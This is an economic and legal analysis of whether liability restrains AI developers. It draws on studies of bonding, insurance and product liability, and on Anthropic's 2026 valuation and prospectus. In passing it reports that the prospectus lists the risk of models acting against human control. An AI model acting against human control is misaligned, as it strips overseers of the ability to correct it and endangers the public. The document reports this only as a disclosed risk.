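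Relocating helps a developer more against copyright claims than against injury claims. A country's copyright law generally covers only copying within its borders, so it matters where a company trains its model. In 2025 Getty dropped its main claim against Stability AI in London because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. Japan and Singapore allow much more copying for AI training than most countries do. The training location matters much less for injury claims, because an American harmed by a chatbot in the United States can usually sue there.

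A foreign developer that wants American customers exposes itself to American courts, which can seize its local bank accounts and the money its customers owe it. Courts have the least power over developers of models that people can download for free, because if a foreign developer earns nothing in the United States, a court there has nothing to seize.

Several Chinese developers release models this way, but they started in China and did not move there to escape lawsuits. Some also sell to Americans. In September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued the Chinese company MiniMax in California over its video generator. No leading American developer appears to have moved its training abroad because of liability. A developer that did so would lose easy access to American researchers and investors, and export controls might keep it from getting the best chips.

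### Keeping quiet about training data

Secrecy costs much less than relocation, and copyright law rewards it. In *Bartz*, a finding of wilfulness would have raised the maximum award by about $58 billion, and messages in which staff discussed pirated books could have helped the plaintiffs prove it. This gives developers a reason not to write such things down or ask where a dataset came from.

Publishing the sources of training data can also lead to a lawsuit. In February 2023, Meta's paper on its first Llama model listed Books3 among the training data, and book authors cited that paper when they filed *Kadrey v. Meta* that July. The Llama 2 paper, released the same month as the lawsuit, said only that the data came from publicly available sources. Documents from the case include an internal Meta memo proposing that the company never publicly disclose its use of LibGen.

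OpenAI deleted two datasets of books from LibGen before authors sued it. The company says it had stopped using them. The plaintiffs suspect it deleted them for legal reasons, and in November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about the deletion.

This is better evidence of deliberate avoidance than anything known about shells or relocation. Still, developers have other reasons for secrecy. When OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's training data in 2023, it cited competition and safety, and a company that has spent heavily on good data has reason not to tell competitors how to reproduce it.

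The law also penalises secrecy to some extent. Reckless infringement also counts as wilful, so a company can't protect itself by refusing to look. The file-sharing service Aimster encrypted its users' traffic and said it could not know what they were copying. Judge Posner ruled in 2003 that this deliberate ignorance was the same as knowledge. Destroying evidence when a lawsuit is likely can further weaken a company's defence. Hummer Winblad failed to keep emails about Napster, and the judge decided that a jury could assume the emails would have hurt the firm's case.

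Hiding training data can make AI less safe even when the lawsuit is only about copyright, because outside researchers then have more trouble explaining why a model behaves badly. Injury lawsuits give developers a more mixed incentive to keep secrets. Records of a known danger can help victims win punitive damages, but a developer that never tested its model would struggle to persuade a jury that it had been careful.

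### Why a frontier developer makes a poor shell

A shell works best when the activity needs little money and the owners can take the profits out quickly. Training the most capable models costs billions of dollars, and cloud providers and chip suppliers will not sign large contracts with a company that has few assets unless someone richer guarantees payment. Investors also expect to own a business that keeps its earnings and grows.

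A developer's most valuable assets are its model, its staff and its expected profits. If the company that sells the model holds these assets, claimants can reach much of their value. A parent company could instead own the model and have a subsidiary with few assets sell access to it. But the parent would still have designed and trained the model, so victims could sue it for its own negligence, and after a catastrophe their claims would be large enough to give them a strong reason to do so.

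Developers keep some assets in separate companies. In 2025 Meta arranged for a joint venture to build a data centre in Louisiana for about $27 billion and rent it to Meta. Funds of the investment firm Blue Owl own most of the venture. The usual explanation is that Meta wanted to build quickly while adding less debt to its own accounts. Whatever its reasons, a developer that rents all its computers has little physical property for victims to collect.

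Shells are a more realistic concern among small companies that build products on someone else's model. Suppose a start-up with $2 million sells a medical chatbot that runs on a large developer's model, and the chatbot injures 100 people who are each owed $1 million. The start-up could pay only 2% of what it owes, so the injured people would also sue the developer. By Brooks's reasoning, the developer will check how start-ups like this one use its model only if it thinks courts are likely to make it pay the other $98 million.

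## Did the threat of ruin make other industries safer?

In several other industries that economists have studied, the threat of ruin seems to have done little to make poor companies careful. Small oil drillers and gas stations polluted less once they had to buy bonds or insurance at prices that depended on their risk. Rich companies had more to lose, and some of them stopped selling a dangerous product instead of making it safer.

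### Texas drillers that had to post a bond

An oil well that has stopped producing can leak into groundwater unless its operator seals, or "plugs", it. Plugging costs money and brings in no revenue, so an operator with few assets can save money by going out of business and leaving its wells unplugged. Regulators call these orphan wells.

In 2001 the Texas legislature required every oil and gas operator to post a bond or similar guarantee. An insurer that issues a bond promises to pay the state up to a fixed amount if the operator does not plug its wells. The operator pays the insurer a premium that depends on the operator's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Operators with up to ten wells needed a $25,000 bond, according to McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*.

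Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the effects of the bond requirement. From March 2002, the state applied the rule to each operator when it renewed its annual licence, in a month the state had assigned, so Boomhower could compare operators that already needed a bond with similar operators that did not yet need one. Figures in the paper's online appendix show that small operators were the most likely to leave the industry.

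| Size of operator | Left in the year before the rule | Left in the rule's first year |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Output fell by about 5% among the smallest 80% of operators, and larger operators with better environmental records took over most of that lost production. Departing operators left behind 65% fewer orphan wells relative to the number of sites they had run. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter. This drop came from small drillers, partly because the worst of them had left. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well uncontrolled, fell by 69%.

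The pollution results are less certain than the exit results, because they mostly compare Texas before and after the change. Boomhower checked them against Louisiana, which had no such change, and still found a 51% fall in blowouts. But the blowout records often did not reliably identify the operator, so the fall may not have come from small drillers.

Surprisingly, these small bonds had large effects. Boomhower puts the average cost to the state of plugging a well and cleaning up the site at $14,300, so a $25,000 bond would cover only 17% of the $143,000 cost for ten wells. Environment Texas' *A Cleaner Path for Oil in Texas* (2020) reports that bonds covered less than 16% of the state's plugging costs in 2015. Because an operator with ten wells could still save money by abandoning them and losing the bond, part of the improvement probably came from insurers turning away operators with poor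 records or charging them more than they could afford.

Small drillers could already lose everything before 2002, but many still left their wells unplugged. They improved when the state made them pay something in advance and gave an insurer a reason to check on them.

### Fuel tanks with and without risk-based premiums

Cleaning up after a leaking underground fuel tank can cost more than a gas station will ever earn. In 1988 federal regulators required tank owners to show that they could cover at least $1 million per leak. Many states then set up funds that paid for cleanups mainly out of fuel taxes. Owners typically paid these funds $100 a year for each tank, regardless of its age, so replacing a rusty tank did not reduce the fee.

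Michigan's fund became insolvent, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. Illinois and Indiana kept their funds. Private premiums depended heavily on the tank's age and construction. In 2004, one large insurer charged $185 a year for some new double-walled tanks and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states.

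| State | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks per 100 sites fell by 1.53 more in Michigan than in Illinois, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's original rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

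About half of the extra fall came from sites that stayed open. Their owners seem to have removed or replaced old tanks sooner, as the premiums encouraged. An owner with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early, at a cost of roughly $2,700. The other half came from sites that closed. The ones Michigan lost had been more likely to leak, though it did not lose a larger share of its sites than Illinois.

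The comparison has weaknesses. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. The Illinois records lack installation dates for 53% of tanks, so it is harder to tell how many were in use. Owners with private insurance may have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues doubt this, because inspectors would probably have found the leaks and fines could reach $11,000 a day. They recommend repeating the study in the nine states that later closed their funds.

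Both systems protected owners from ruin, so the study shows the effect of pricing risk but not the effect of the threat of ruin. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) does address that threat. It argues that fines after a leak fail with small tank owners, who can escape them through bankruptcy, but that insurance can work.

### Pilots who could no longer sue

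A manufacturer's liability can also change how carefully people use its product. If the manufacturer pays for part of the loss after a crash, the pilot has slightly less reason to avoid one. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. The manufacturers had designed and sold those planes long before, so any change in the planes' accident rate had to come mainly from owners and pilots.

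Helland and Tabarrok (2012) found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* that the planes became safer when their makers' liability ended. The chance of an accident fell by about 13.6%, Tabarrok reports in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Helland and Tabarrok's 2008 working paper estimated the fall at about 11%, and found nearly the same effect in planes that turned 18 years old in the years after the law passed. Owners retired the exempt planes sooner, and pilots flew them less at night, when crashes are more often fatal. Accident records also suggest that pilots of these planes wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often.

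One of the study's checks, which compared only 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes, was inconclusive. Accidents fell by about 15%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The study also cannot show whether liability makes manufacturers design safer planes, because it covers only planes whose designs were already fixed.

Liability may have made flying more dangerous in another way, by keeping new planes off the market. Annual sales of small aircraft in the United States fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Cessna stopped building its small piston-engine planes, and Piper went bankrupt. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) report that the industry's liability costs rose 775% between 1976 and 1986. They estimate that the resulting ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% during 1981–2000. High prices also led some buyers to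 choose homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

Nelson and Drews blame liability for the 90% fall in sales, but they probably overstate its role. Recession, high interest rates and a large supply of used planes also reduced sales. Still, Helland and Tabarrok note that Cessna and Piper both returned to the market soon after the 1994 law, so liability was probably a substantial part of the problem.

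### Suppliers that stopped selling

The chemical company DuPont supplied Teflon to Vitek, a small Texas company that made jaw implants, and earned only a few cents from the Teflon in each implant. Many of the implants broke down in patients' jaws. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars defending itself. In the early 1990s, DuPont and other large chemical companies stopped or restricted sales of material for permanent implants.

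*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) used this episode to study how suppliers' liability affects invention. It compared implants with other medical technologies before and after the lawsuits, and found that implant innovation fell sharply. Patenting of the raw materials did not fall significantly, probably because the suppliers sold most of their plastics for other uses. The suppliers' legal risk therefore mainly harmed the businesses that depended on them.

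Measures of innovation do not count injuries, and some of the implants that nobody developed might have been dangerous. Still, the suppliers could do little to make implants safer, because they did not design them. Refusing to sell was the easiest way to avoid being sued.

Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), a later study of medical device companies, found a narrower effect. Companies introduced fewer new products in device categories that had attracted lawsuits, even if they had not been sued themselves. The decline did not spread to other categories, and the companies' patenting did not slow.

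In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from most liability. A supplier can still be liable if it also made or sold the implant, or if its material did not meet the agreed specifications. The exemption removed the main reason for suppliers to refuse to sell to implant makers, but someone injured by an implant from a bankrupt company like Vitek may now have nobody to sue.

Vaccine makers also withdrew. In 1976 they and their insurers refused to take part in a national swine flu vaccination campaign without liability protection, so Congress made the federal government liable instead. In the 1980s parents sued over the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, alleging that it caused brain damage. Later research gave little support to most of these claims.

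By the mid-1980s there were more than 200 such suits a year, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Two of the three American makers of the vaccine stopped selling it. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, supplies ran so short that health officials advised doctors to postpone booster doses.

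Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation fund paid for by a tax on each vaccine dose. Injured people had to apply to the fund first, but could reject its award and sue the maker, which LSU Law's *The Vaccine Compensation Act* describes as a major flaw. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the 1986 law bars claims over a vaccine's design.

Lederle's price fell from $11.40 a dose in 1986 to $5.41, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. The company credited the fund and the fall in lawsuits. But buyers also paid a tax of $4.56 a dose, so they saved only about 13%. Much of the cost of injuries had moved from the company to the fund.

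Lawsuits damaged the vaccine industry less than is sometimes claimed. Shot of Prevention's *How the Fall of Vaccine Manufacturers Could Impact Public Health*, a post on a vaccine advocacy blog, blames them for a fall from 26 manufacturers in 1967 to three in 1986, but that decline began long before the wave of suits in the 1980s. Shortages of several childhood vaccines also returned in 2000–02, when makers had had liability protection for more than a decade, so low profits and manufacturing problems must have mattered too.

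The lawsuits do not appear to have produced a safer vaccine quickly. Japan began using a whooping cough vaccine with milder side effects in 1981. American regulators approved one for infants in 1996, ten years after Congress limited makers' liability.

### More care, less activity or a different company

The table sorts these findings by how people and companies responded. The aircraft finding covers how they responded when makers' liability for old planes ended.

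| Industry | Care | Activity | Who supplied the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas oil wells | Small drillers broke fewer rules | Small drillers produced about 5% less | Larger drillers with better records took over |
| Fuel tanks | Owners replaced old tanks sooner | No extra closures overall | Leak-prone sites closed |
| Small aircraft | Pilots took more precautions | Pilots flew less at night | Makers returned |
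| Medical implants | Not measured | Innovation fell | Large suppliers withdrew |
| Whooping cough vaccine | No clear improvement | Supplies ran short | Two of three makers left |

In Texas, richer companies replaced poorer ones, whereas in implants and vaccines large companies withdrew. The difference probably depends on whether the law makes poor companies show that they can pay damages. Suppose a chemical company worth $10 billion makes $1 million a year from implant materials, with a 0.1% yearly chance of a lawsuit that would ruin it. It would lose an average of $10 million a year to such lawsuits, so it should stop selling the materials. A company worth $5 million that faces the same risk would lose an average of only $5,000 a year, so it can sell them at a profit. Liability alone would therefore replace the rich company with the poor one. If both had to buy full insurance, the poor company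 would lose this advantage.

Where guarantees are too small, dangerous property can still pass to companies that cannot pay. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) followed hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells in four states, including Texas. Wells with little revenue left were especially likely to be transferred, often to smaller companies. Among wells that had stopped producing, transferred wells were five percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026).

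Small companies with lower costs can sometimes run a poor well at a profit, so not every sale was a way to avoid liability. But required guarantees are often too low to make companies plug their wells, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026). The wells study fits the earlier evidence from subsidiaries and small firms that pollution was worse where the company responsible could not pay for it.

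### Which lessons apply to AI

Like DuPont, an AI developer supplies the same product to many businesses for different uses. Suppose a developer earns $50,000 a year from a company that makes a medical chatbot, and a single injury lawsuit would cost $5 million to defend. Even with only a 2% yearly chance of being sued, the developer's expected defense costs would be $100,000 a year, twice what it earns from that customer. It might then ban medical uses, and the chatbot company might switch to a free model whose developer has little to lose. Patients would be no safer unless the new model was at least as good.

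The comparison with DuPont is imperfect because an AI developer can do more to prevent injuries. DuPont could not redesign a jaw implant, but a developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how customers use it. A company that sells little except AI would also find it much harder to leave the business. Google and Meta have large businesses outside AI, as DuPont had outside implants, but both have kept releasing models while facing lawsuits.

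The effect of liability on safety also depends on who is at risk. When pilots lost the right to sue, they became more careful because their own lives were at stake. Some adults who use AI tools might check a model's advice more carefully if they could not sue over it. But a child or someone with delusions may be unable to check it, and the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model. Oil wells and fuel tanks are better comparisons for such attacks, because most of the people they harm also have no dealings with the company.

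AI safety can also have large fixed costs. A $500 million safety programme costs $5 per user for a developer with 100 million users, but $500 per user for one with a million. Gas stations had a similar problem on a smaller scale. The industry believed that only busy stations could afford the better tanks that regulators required, and 65% of the Michigan sites in use in 1990 closed over the next 14 years. Requiring AI developers to prove that they can pay might also leave fewer and larger companies, as such a requirement did in Texas.

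But a new tank protects only the site where the owner installs it, while competitors can often copy what an AI developer learns about safety. Trout argues that this copying is one reason AI companies do too little safety research.

The studies are least useful for predicting how liability would affect catastrophes. Michigan had well over 1,000 fuel leaks a year in the early 1990s, so insurers could learn which tanks leaked and economists could detect a 23% fall. If five AI developers each had a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, researchers would expect about five catastrophes in a century. Halving the risk would reduce that to two or three, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

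The harms in these studies were also small enough to insure. A typical fuel leak cost $125,000 to clean up, and the required policy covered at least $1 million. Even Texas's $25,000 bond, which was far too small, would pay for about 17% of the cost of plugging ten wells. A guarantee for the same share of a $1 trillion AI disaster would need to be about $170 billion, more than eight times the most that Trout thinks any company can buy.

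## Are today's AI developers rich enough for liability to restrain them?

Anthropic's value has grown about 26-fold since early 2025, so it could now pay damages that would have ruined it then. Google and Meta could already pay such damages then, and many smaller developers still cannot. No developer could pay for the worst disasters. The richest developers may also fear falling behind a competitor more than they fear damages.

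### Anthropic's value since 2025

When Judge Alsup certified the *Bartz* class in July 2025, Anthropic's latest announced valuation was about $60 billion. That September, investors valued it at $183 billion. Its valuation reached $965 billion in May 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, and by December 3 the company was worth $1,580 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). The table compares these values with the maximum damages in *Bartz* and with the $1,000 billion disaster from the earlier examples.

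| Date | Anthropic's value | $72.4 billion divided by value | $1,000 billion divided by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | about $60 billion | 1.2 | 17 |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | 0.08 | 1.0 |
| December 3, 2026 | $1,580 billion | 0.05 | 0.6 |

In the earlier example, a $2 billion precaution halved a 1% chance of that disaster. It was worth buying only for a developer with more than $400 billion to lose under strict liability, or more than $200 billion under negligence. If ruin would cost the owners the company's whole value, Anthropic had too little to lose in 2025 for the precaution to be worth buying under either rule. Since May 2026 it has had enough to lose under both, although neither the law nor the danger in the example has changed.

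### Other developers

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, so a claim as large as the *Bartz* maximum of $72 billion would be about 8% of its value. Meta was worth $1.63 trillion on December 3. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $130 billion in 2025 and could have paid such a claim out of seven months' profit. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

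Liability can more easily exceed the value of a smaller company. Investors valued the French developer Mistral at €11.7 billion in September 2025, so the *Bartz* maximum would have been about five times its value. Trout lists the American start-up Imbue with a valuation of around $1 billion and yearly revenue under $10 million.

Open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, range from large companies such as Alibaba to volunteer groups with almost no money. MiniMax, the Chinese company that Disney sued, raised about $620 million when it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Damages of $150,000 per work for about 4,100 works would use up all of that.

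### Could a developer pay $20 billion?

Trout asks whether each leading developer could bear a sudden liability of $20 billion, which he estimates is the most that insurers would cover for one company. He used 2025 figures, and several of his answers already look out of date.

| Developer | Trout's assessment | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | Could almost certainly pay | Meta agreed to pay $18 billion in one settlement |
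| OpenAI | Unclear, because investors might supply more money or try to sell | Raised $122 billion |
| Anthropic | At risk of bankruptcy, but the likeliest start-up to raise more money | Had $131 billion on hand by October 2026 |
| xAI | Better placed than the other start-ups | Became part of SpaceX |
| Mistral, Cohere, Imbue | Would plausibly go bankrupt | Mistral's valuation rose, but was still below $20 billion in September 2025 |

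Meta's settlement with the states was close to a real-life version of the test. It cost about 1% of the company's market value.

Anthropic is now easily rich enough for liability to restrain it. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in October, and the company's public offering and a private share sale brought in about another $119.5 billion before expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Joins Direxion’s Trillions ETF* (2026). A small part of that went to existing shareholders selling their shares. This suggests Anthropic has around $250 billion, less whatever it has spent since October.

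Trout's conclusion about xAI relied partly on the wealth of its backer, Elon Musk. But limited liability means Musk would not have to pay the company's damages, so his wealth supports that conclusion less than it seems to. He would have a financial reason to rescue xAI only if it would then be worth more than he spent on the rescue.

Trout was surprised to conclude that being judgment-proof is not the main reason these companies take too little care. He argues that the standard model counts only a company's present assets and leaves out its future profits and everything else its leaders care about. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would run OpenAI and xAI much the same way if the companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident.

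That argument rests on intuition, and the intuition doesn't clearly favour liability. If having another $80 billion at stake would not change how these companies behave, damages may have little influence even on a developer that can pay them.

### Larger disasters

Weil, by Trout's account, treats judgment-proofness as the industry's main distortion. Friedman likewise argues that no single company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. They disagree with Trout less than it appears, because they are considering different amounts of harm. Trout chose $20 billion because insurers could cover it, and he deliberately avoids estimating how large developers' liabilities might become. The table compares several possible claims with Anthropic's resources.

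| Claim | Share of $250 billion in cash | Share of $1,580 billion market value |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (Trout's test) | 8% | 1% |
| $72.4 billion (*Bartz* maximum) | 29% | 5% |
| $125 billion (Hurricane Katrina) | 50% | 8% |
| $200 billion (100,000 deaths at $2 million each) | 80% | 13% |
| $1,300 billion (the same deaths at $13 million each) | 520% | 82% |
| $16,000 billion (COVID-19's cost to the United States) | 6,400% | 1,010% |

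Friedman's two examples are Hurricane Katrina and a pandemic. Anthropic could now pay for another Katrina, at least on paper, but a pandemic would cost ten times Anthropic's market value and about four times the combined value of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

So Trout is right about accidents that cost tens of billions of dollars, at least for the richest developers, and Friedman is right about pandemics. For harms between these, the answer depends on how much of the harm courts make the developer pay for and how much of its market value the developer could turn into cash.

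### Why market value overstates what victims could collect

Anthropic's public offering raised a record $81.3 billion. The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), so the offering raised only about 5% of that value. Nobody has tested whether investors would pay close to the offer price for the remaining shares. To pay a $200 billion judgment entirely by selling shares, Anthropic would need a sale about two and a half times as large as its record offering, just after losing in court.

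The price can also change quickly. Anthropic's shares reached $114.99 on their first day, closed below $83 on November 25 and were back at $121.04 on December 3. According to *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value* (Duprey, 2026), the company lost nearly $500 billion of value in its first four trading days because of rising interest rates, its unusual share classes and doubts about its profits. That loss, which no lawsuit caused, was almost seven times the maximum in *Bartz*.

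Most of the value comes from profits that investors expect in the future. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. Its December market value was about 23 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* described a similar ratio in the spring as a premium based on the assumption that very fast growth would continue.

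A disaster would damage those expectations just as the claims arrived. BP's shares lost more than half their value in the ten weeks after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. An AI disaster might also harm every other developer. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its nuclear reactors for several years, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. In that case, the companies most likely to buy a failed AI developer's business would also be short of money.

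A fall in value caused by the disaster reduces how much the victims can collect, but it doesn't make the owners less careful beforehand. Suppose investors value a developer at $1,500 billion. A disaster would drive away customers and leave the business worth $400 billion, and courts would award the victims $1,000 billion. The victims could collect at most 40% of what they are owed. The owners would lose the full $1,500 billion, with $1,100 billion lost as the business collapsed and the remaining $400 billion going to the victims.

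A precaution that cuts the chance of this disaster by half a percentage point is worth $7.5 billion to those owners. Only $2 billion of that comes from liability, and the rest comes from the damage the disaster would do to the business even without liability. A high valuation can therefore make a developer careful even when the law provides less than half of the incentive. If the share price had already collapsed for an unrelated reason, the owners would have less to lose and less reason to pay for the precaution.

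### Staff, models and computers

After its oil spill, BP raised about $38 billion by selling oil fields, refineries and other property. As Trout points out, most of an AI start-up's assets are software, reputation and the knowledge of its staff, which are much harder to sell in a crisis. In California, staff can also leave for a competitor, because the state doesn't enforce agreements that prevent it. Within days of OpenAI's board dismissing Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft.

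A trained model is easier to sell, since it is a set of files. But few customers would want the model that caused the disaster, and older models lose value as competitors release better ones.

An AI developer may rent its computers, in which case victims couldn't claim them as compensation. In June 2026, *Anthropic's S-1*, a page on the investment site Augment, described a reported deal of about $36 billion in which a separate company would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. At that point, nobody had publicly confirmed that the deal was complete.

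### Suppliers would compete with victims

Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing, including $121 billion for Google's cloud services. At the average of about $45 billion a year, $250 billion in cash would cover the first five or six years if revenue paid for none of it. A developer with such commitments could not pay most of its cash to victims and carry on as before.

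If the developer went bankrupt, it could cancel these contracts, but its suppliers could then claim what they lost, minus whatever they could earn by renting the computers to someone else. Unless the suppliers had collateral, they would usually have the same priority for payment as the victims. Here is how that might affect the victims if a developer had $250 billion in cash and no other assets, owed victims $200 billion and had promised suppliers $900 billion.

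| Share of the promised sum that suppliers recover from other customers | Suppliers' claim | What victims collect |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $200 billion |
| 70% | $270 billion | $106 billion |
| 40% | $540 billion | $68 billion |

If the disaster frightened customers and reduced demand for AI everywhere, suppliers would recover the least, and victims would therefore do worst.

Some commitments would not become large claims. For example, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until 2029, but either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice.

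### Rivalry can cancel the effect of wealth

A richer developer has more to lose in a disaster, but it may also lose more by moving slowly. In a hypothetical case, a safety test would halve a 1% chance of ruin but delay a new model by two months, letting competitors take 2% of the company's value.

| Developer's value | Gain from lower risk of ruin | Loss from delay |
|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
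| $1,580 billion | $7.9 billion | $31.6 billion |

Neither developer would run the test. Greater wealth makes it easier to justify a precaution with a fixed price, but not one whose cost grows in proportion to the company. Many of the most important safety decisions, such as whether to postpone a release, probably involve costs that grow this way.

Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the company sees its position in much this way. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. He also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone, because a slowdown would be useless unless the whole industry took part. Musk has described the same pressure. In remarks that Friedman quotes, Musk recalled "dragging my feet" on AI and robots before deciding that they would arrive with or without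 him.

Competition rewards safety work that customers notice, such as making chatbots invent fewer facts, but Trout argues that it leads companies to neglect rare catastrophes. As evidence, he cites reports that companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's decision in 2024 to disband its team working on controlling future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This evidence fits his argument, but the survey measures researchers' opinions, and none of the evidence shows how much companies should have spent on safety.

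### Confident founders

Founders may also underestimate the risk. If they believe a 1% chance of disaster is really 0.1%, halving it will seem a tenth as valuable. Under strict liability, they would then buy the $2 billion precaution only if they thought they had at least $4 trillion to lose, rather than $400 billion.

Trout adds that competition may favor developers who make this mistake. In an auction for something of uncertain value, the bidder who most overestimates its value often wins, which economists call the winner's curse. Likewise, if several developers can build a dangerous system and each judges the risk separately, the first to release it may be the one that most underestimates the danger. This can happen even if every founder wants only to benefit the public.

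The leaders of these companies don't all sound overconfident. Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and Anthropic told investors that some of its staff worry about existential risk. But someone can believe that AI is very dangerous and still be too confident that their own company will handle it better than its competitors would, which gives them a reason to keep developing it.

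### Expecting the government to help

A company may also take more risk if it expects the government to bear some of the losses. Trout calls this charity hazard. He thinks it is a growing danger in AI because politicians in both major American parties increasingly see the industry as vital to the economy and national security.

Congress has protected companies from liability after a disaster. Within two weeks of the September 11 attacks, it gave airlines $5 billion in cash, offered them $10 billion in loan guarantees, and limited the liability of the airlines involved to their insurance coverage. A developer that expected similar treatment would have less reason to fear a claim larger than its assets.

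Still, a rescue often does little for a company's owners. When the US government saved the insurer AIG in 2008, it took a stake of almost 80%, and the existing shareholders lost most of their money. Trout found little sign of such government help after the Deepwater Horizon spill. The public might also demand that the government punish an AI developer instead of saving it. According to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus lists nationalisation as a risk.

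In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee loans for AI chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. Her suggestion was about financing expansion, so it does not show that anyone at the company expects government help after an accident.

Of these forces, rivalry probably does the most to weaken liability's effect on the richest developers. A rescue may never come, and founders' confidence is hard to measure, but with every release, companies stand to lose ground to rivals if they delay.

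### Have developers responded to liability?

Developers have changed their products after injury lawsuits. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued. Character.AI announced that October that it would stop letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a year after it was first sued over a death. Both companies also faced bad publicity and pressure from politicians, so the lawsuits may not be the only cause. Neither company was responding to a claim as large as its value. Together with Anthropic's switch from pirated books to purchased ones, these changes suggest that developers respond to liability when the harm is specific and the remedy is fairly cheap.

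There is much less evidence about catastrophes. Anthropic devoted about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its prospectus to risks, including the risk that its models might act against human control. It did so partly because investors might sue, but describing a danger takes far less effort than preventing it.

Directors have little personal reason to fear injury claims, because victims normally sue the company. Delaware, where Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated, also lets companies protect directors from paying damages to shareholders for careless decisions. Shareholders can still sue directors who fail to make a good-faith effort to oversee safety. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, Boeing's directors settled such a suit for $237.5 million in 2021. Their insurers paid, but Boeing also agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience. Such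 suits may therefore improve a board's supervision even when the directors pay nothing themselves.

Anthropic's structure further weakens the link between owners' losses and management decisions. The founders control 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters through a special share that carries no right to profits, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can choose most of the board. The directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects, though under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. These directors might take precautions that Shavell's profit-seeking owner would refuse, but they might also care less about a fall in the share price. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks suited to good corporate governance, but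 not specifically to AI safety.

Employees rarely pay damages themselves, since victims usually pursue the employer, but many of them own shares in the company. Those shares give them a reason to protect the company from ruin, but also to want fast growth. Public protests by staff over safety show that some employees care about the danger, though liability may not be the reason.

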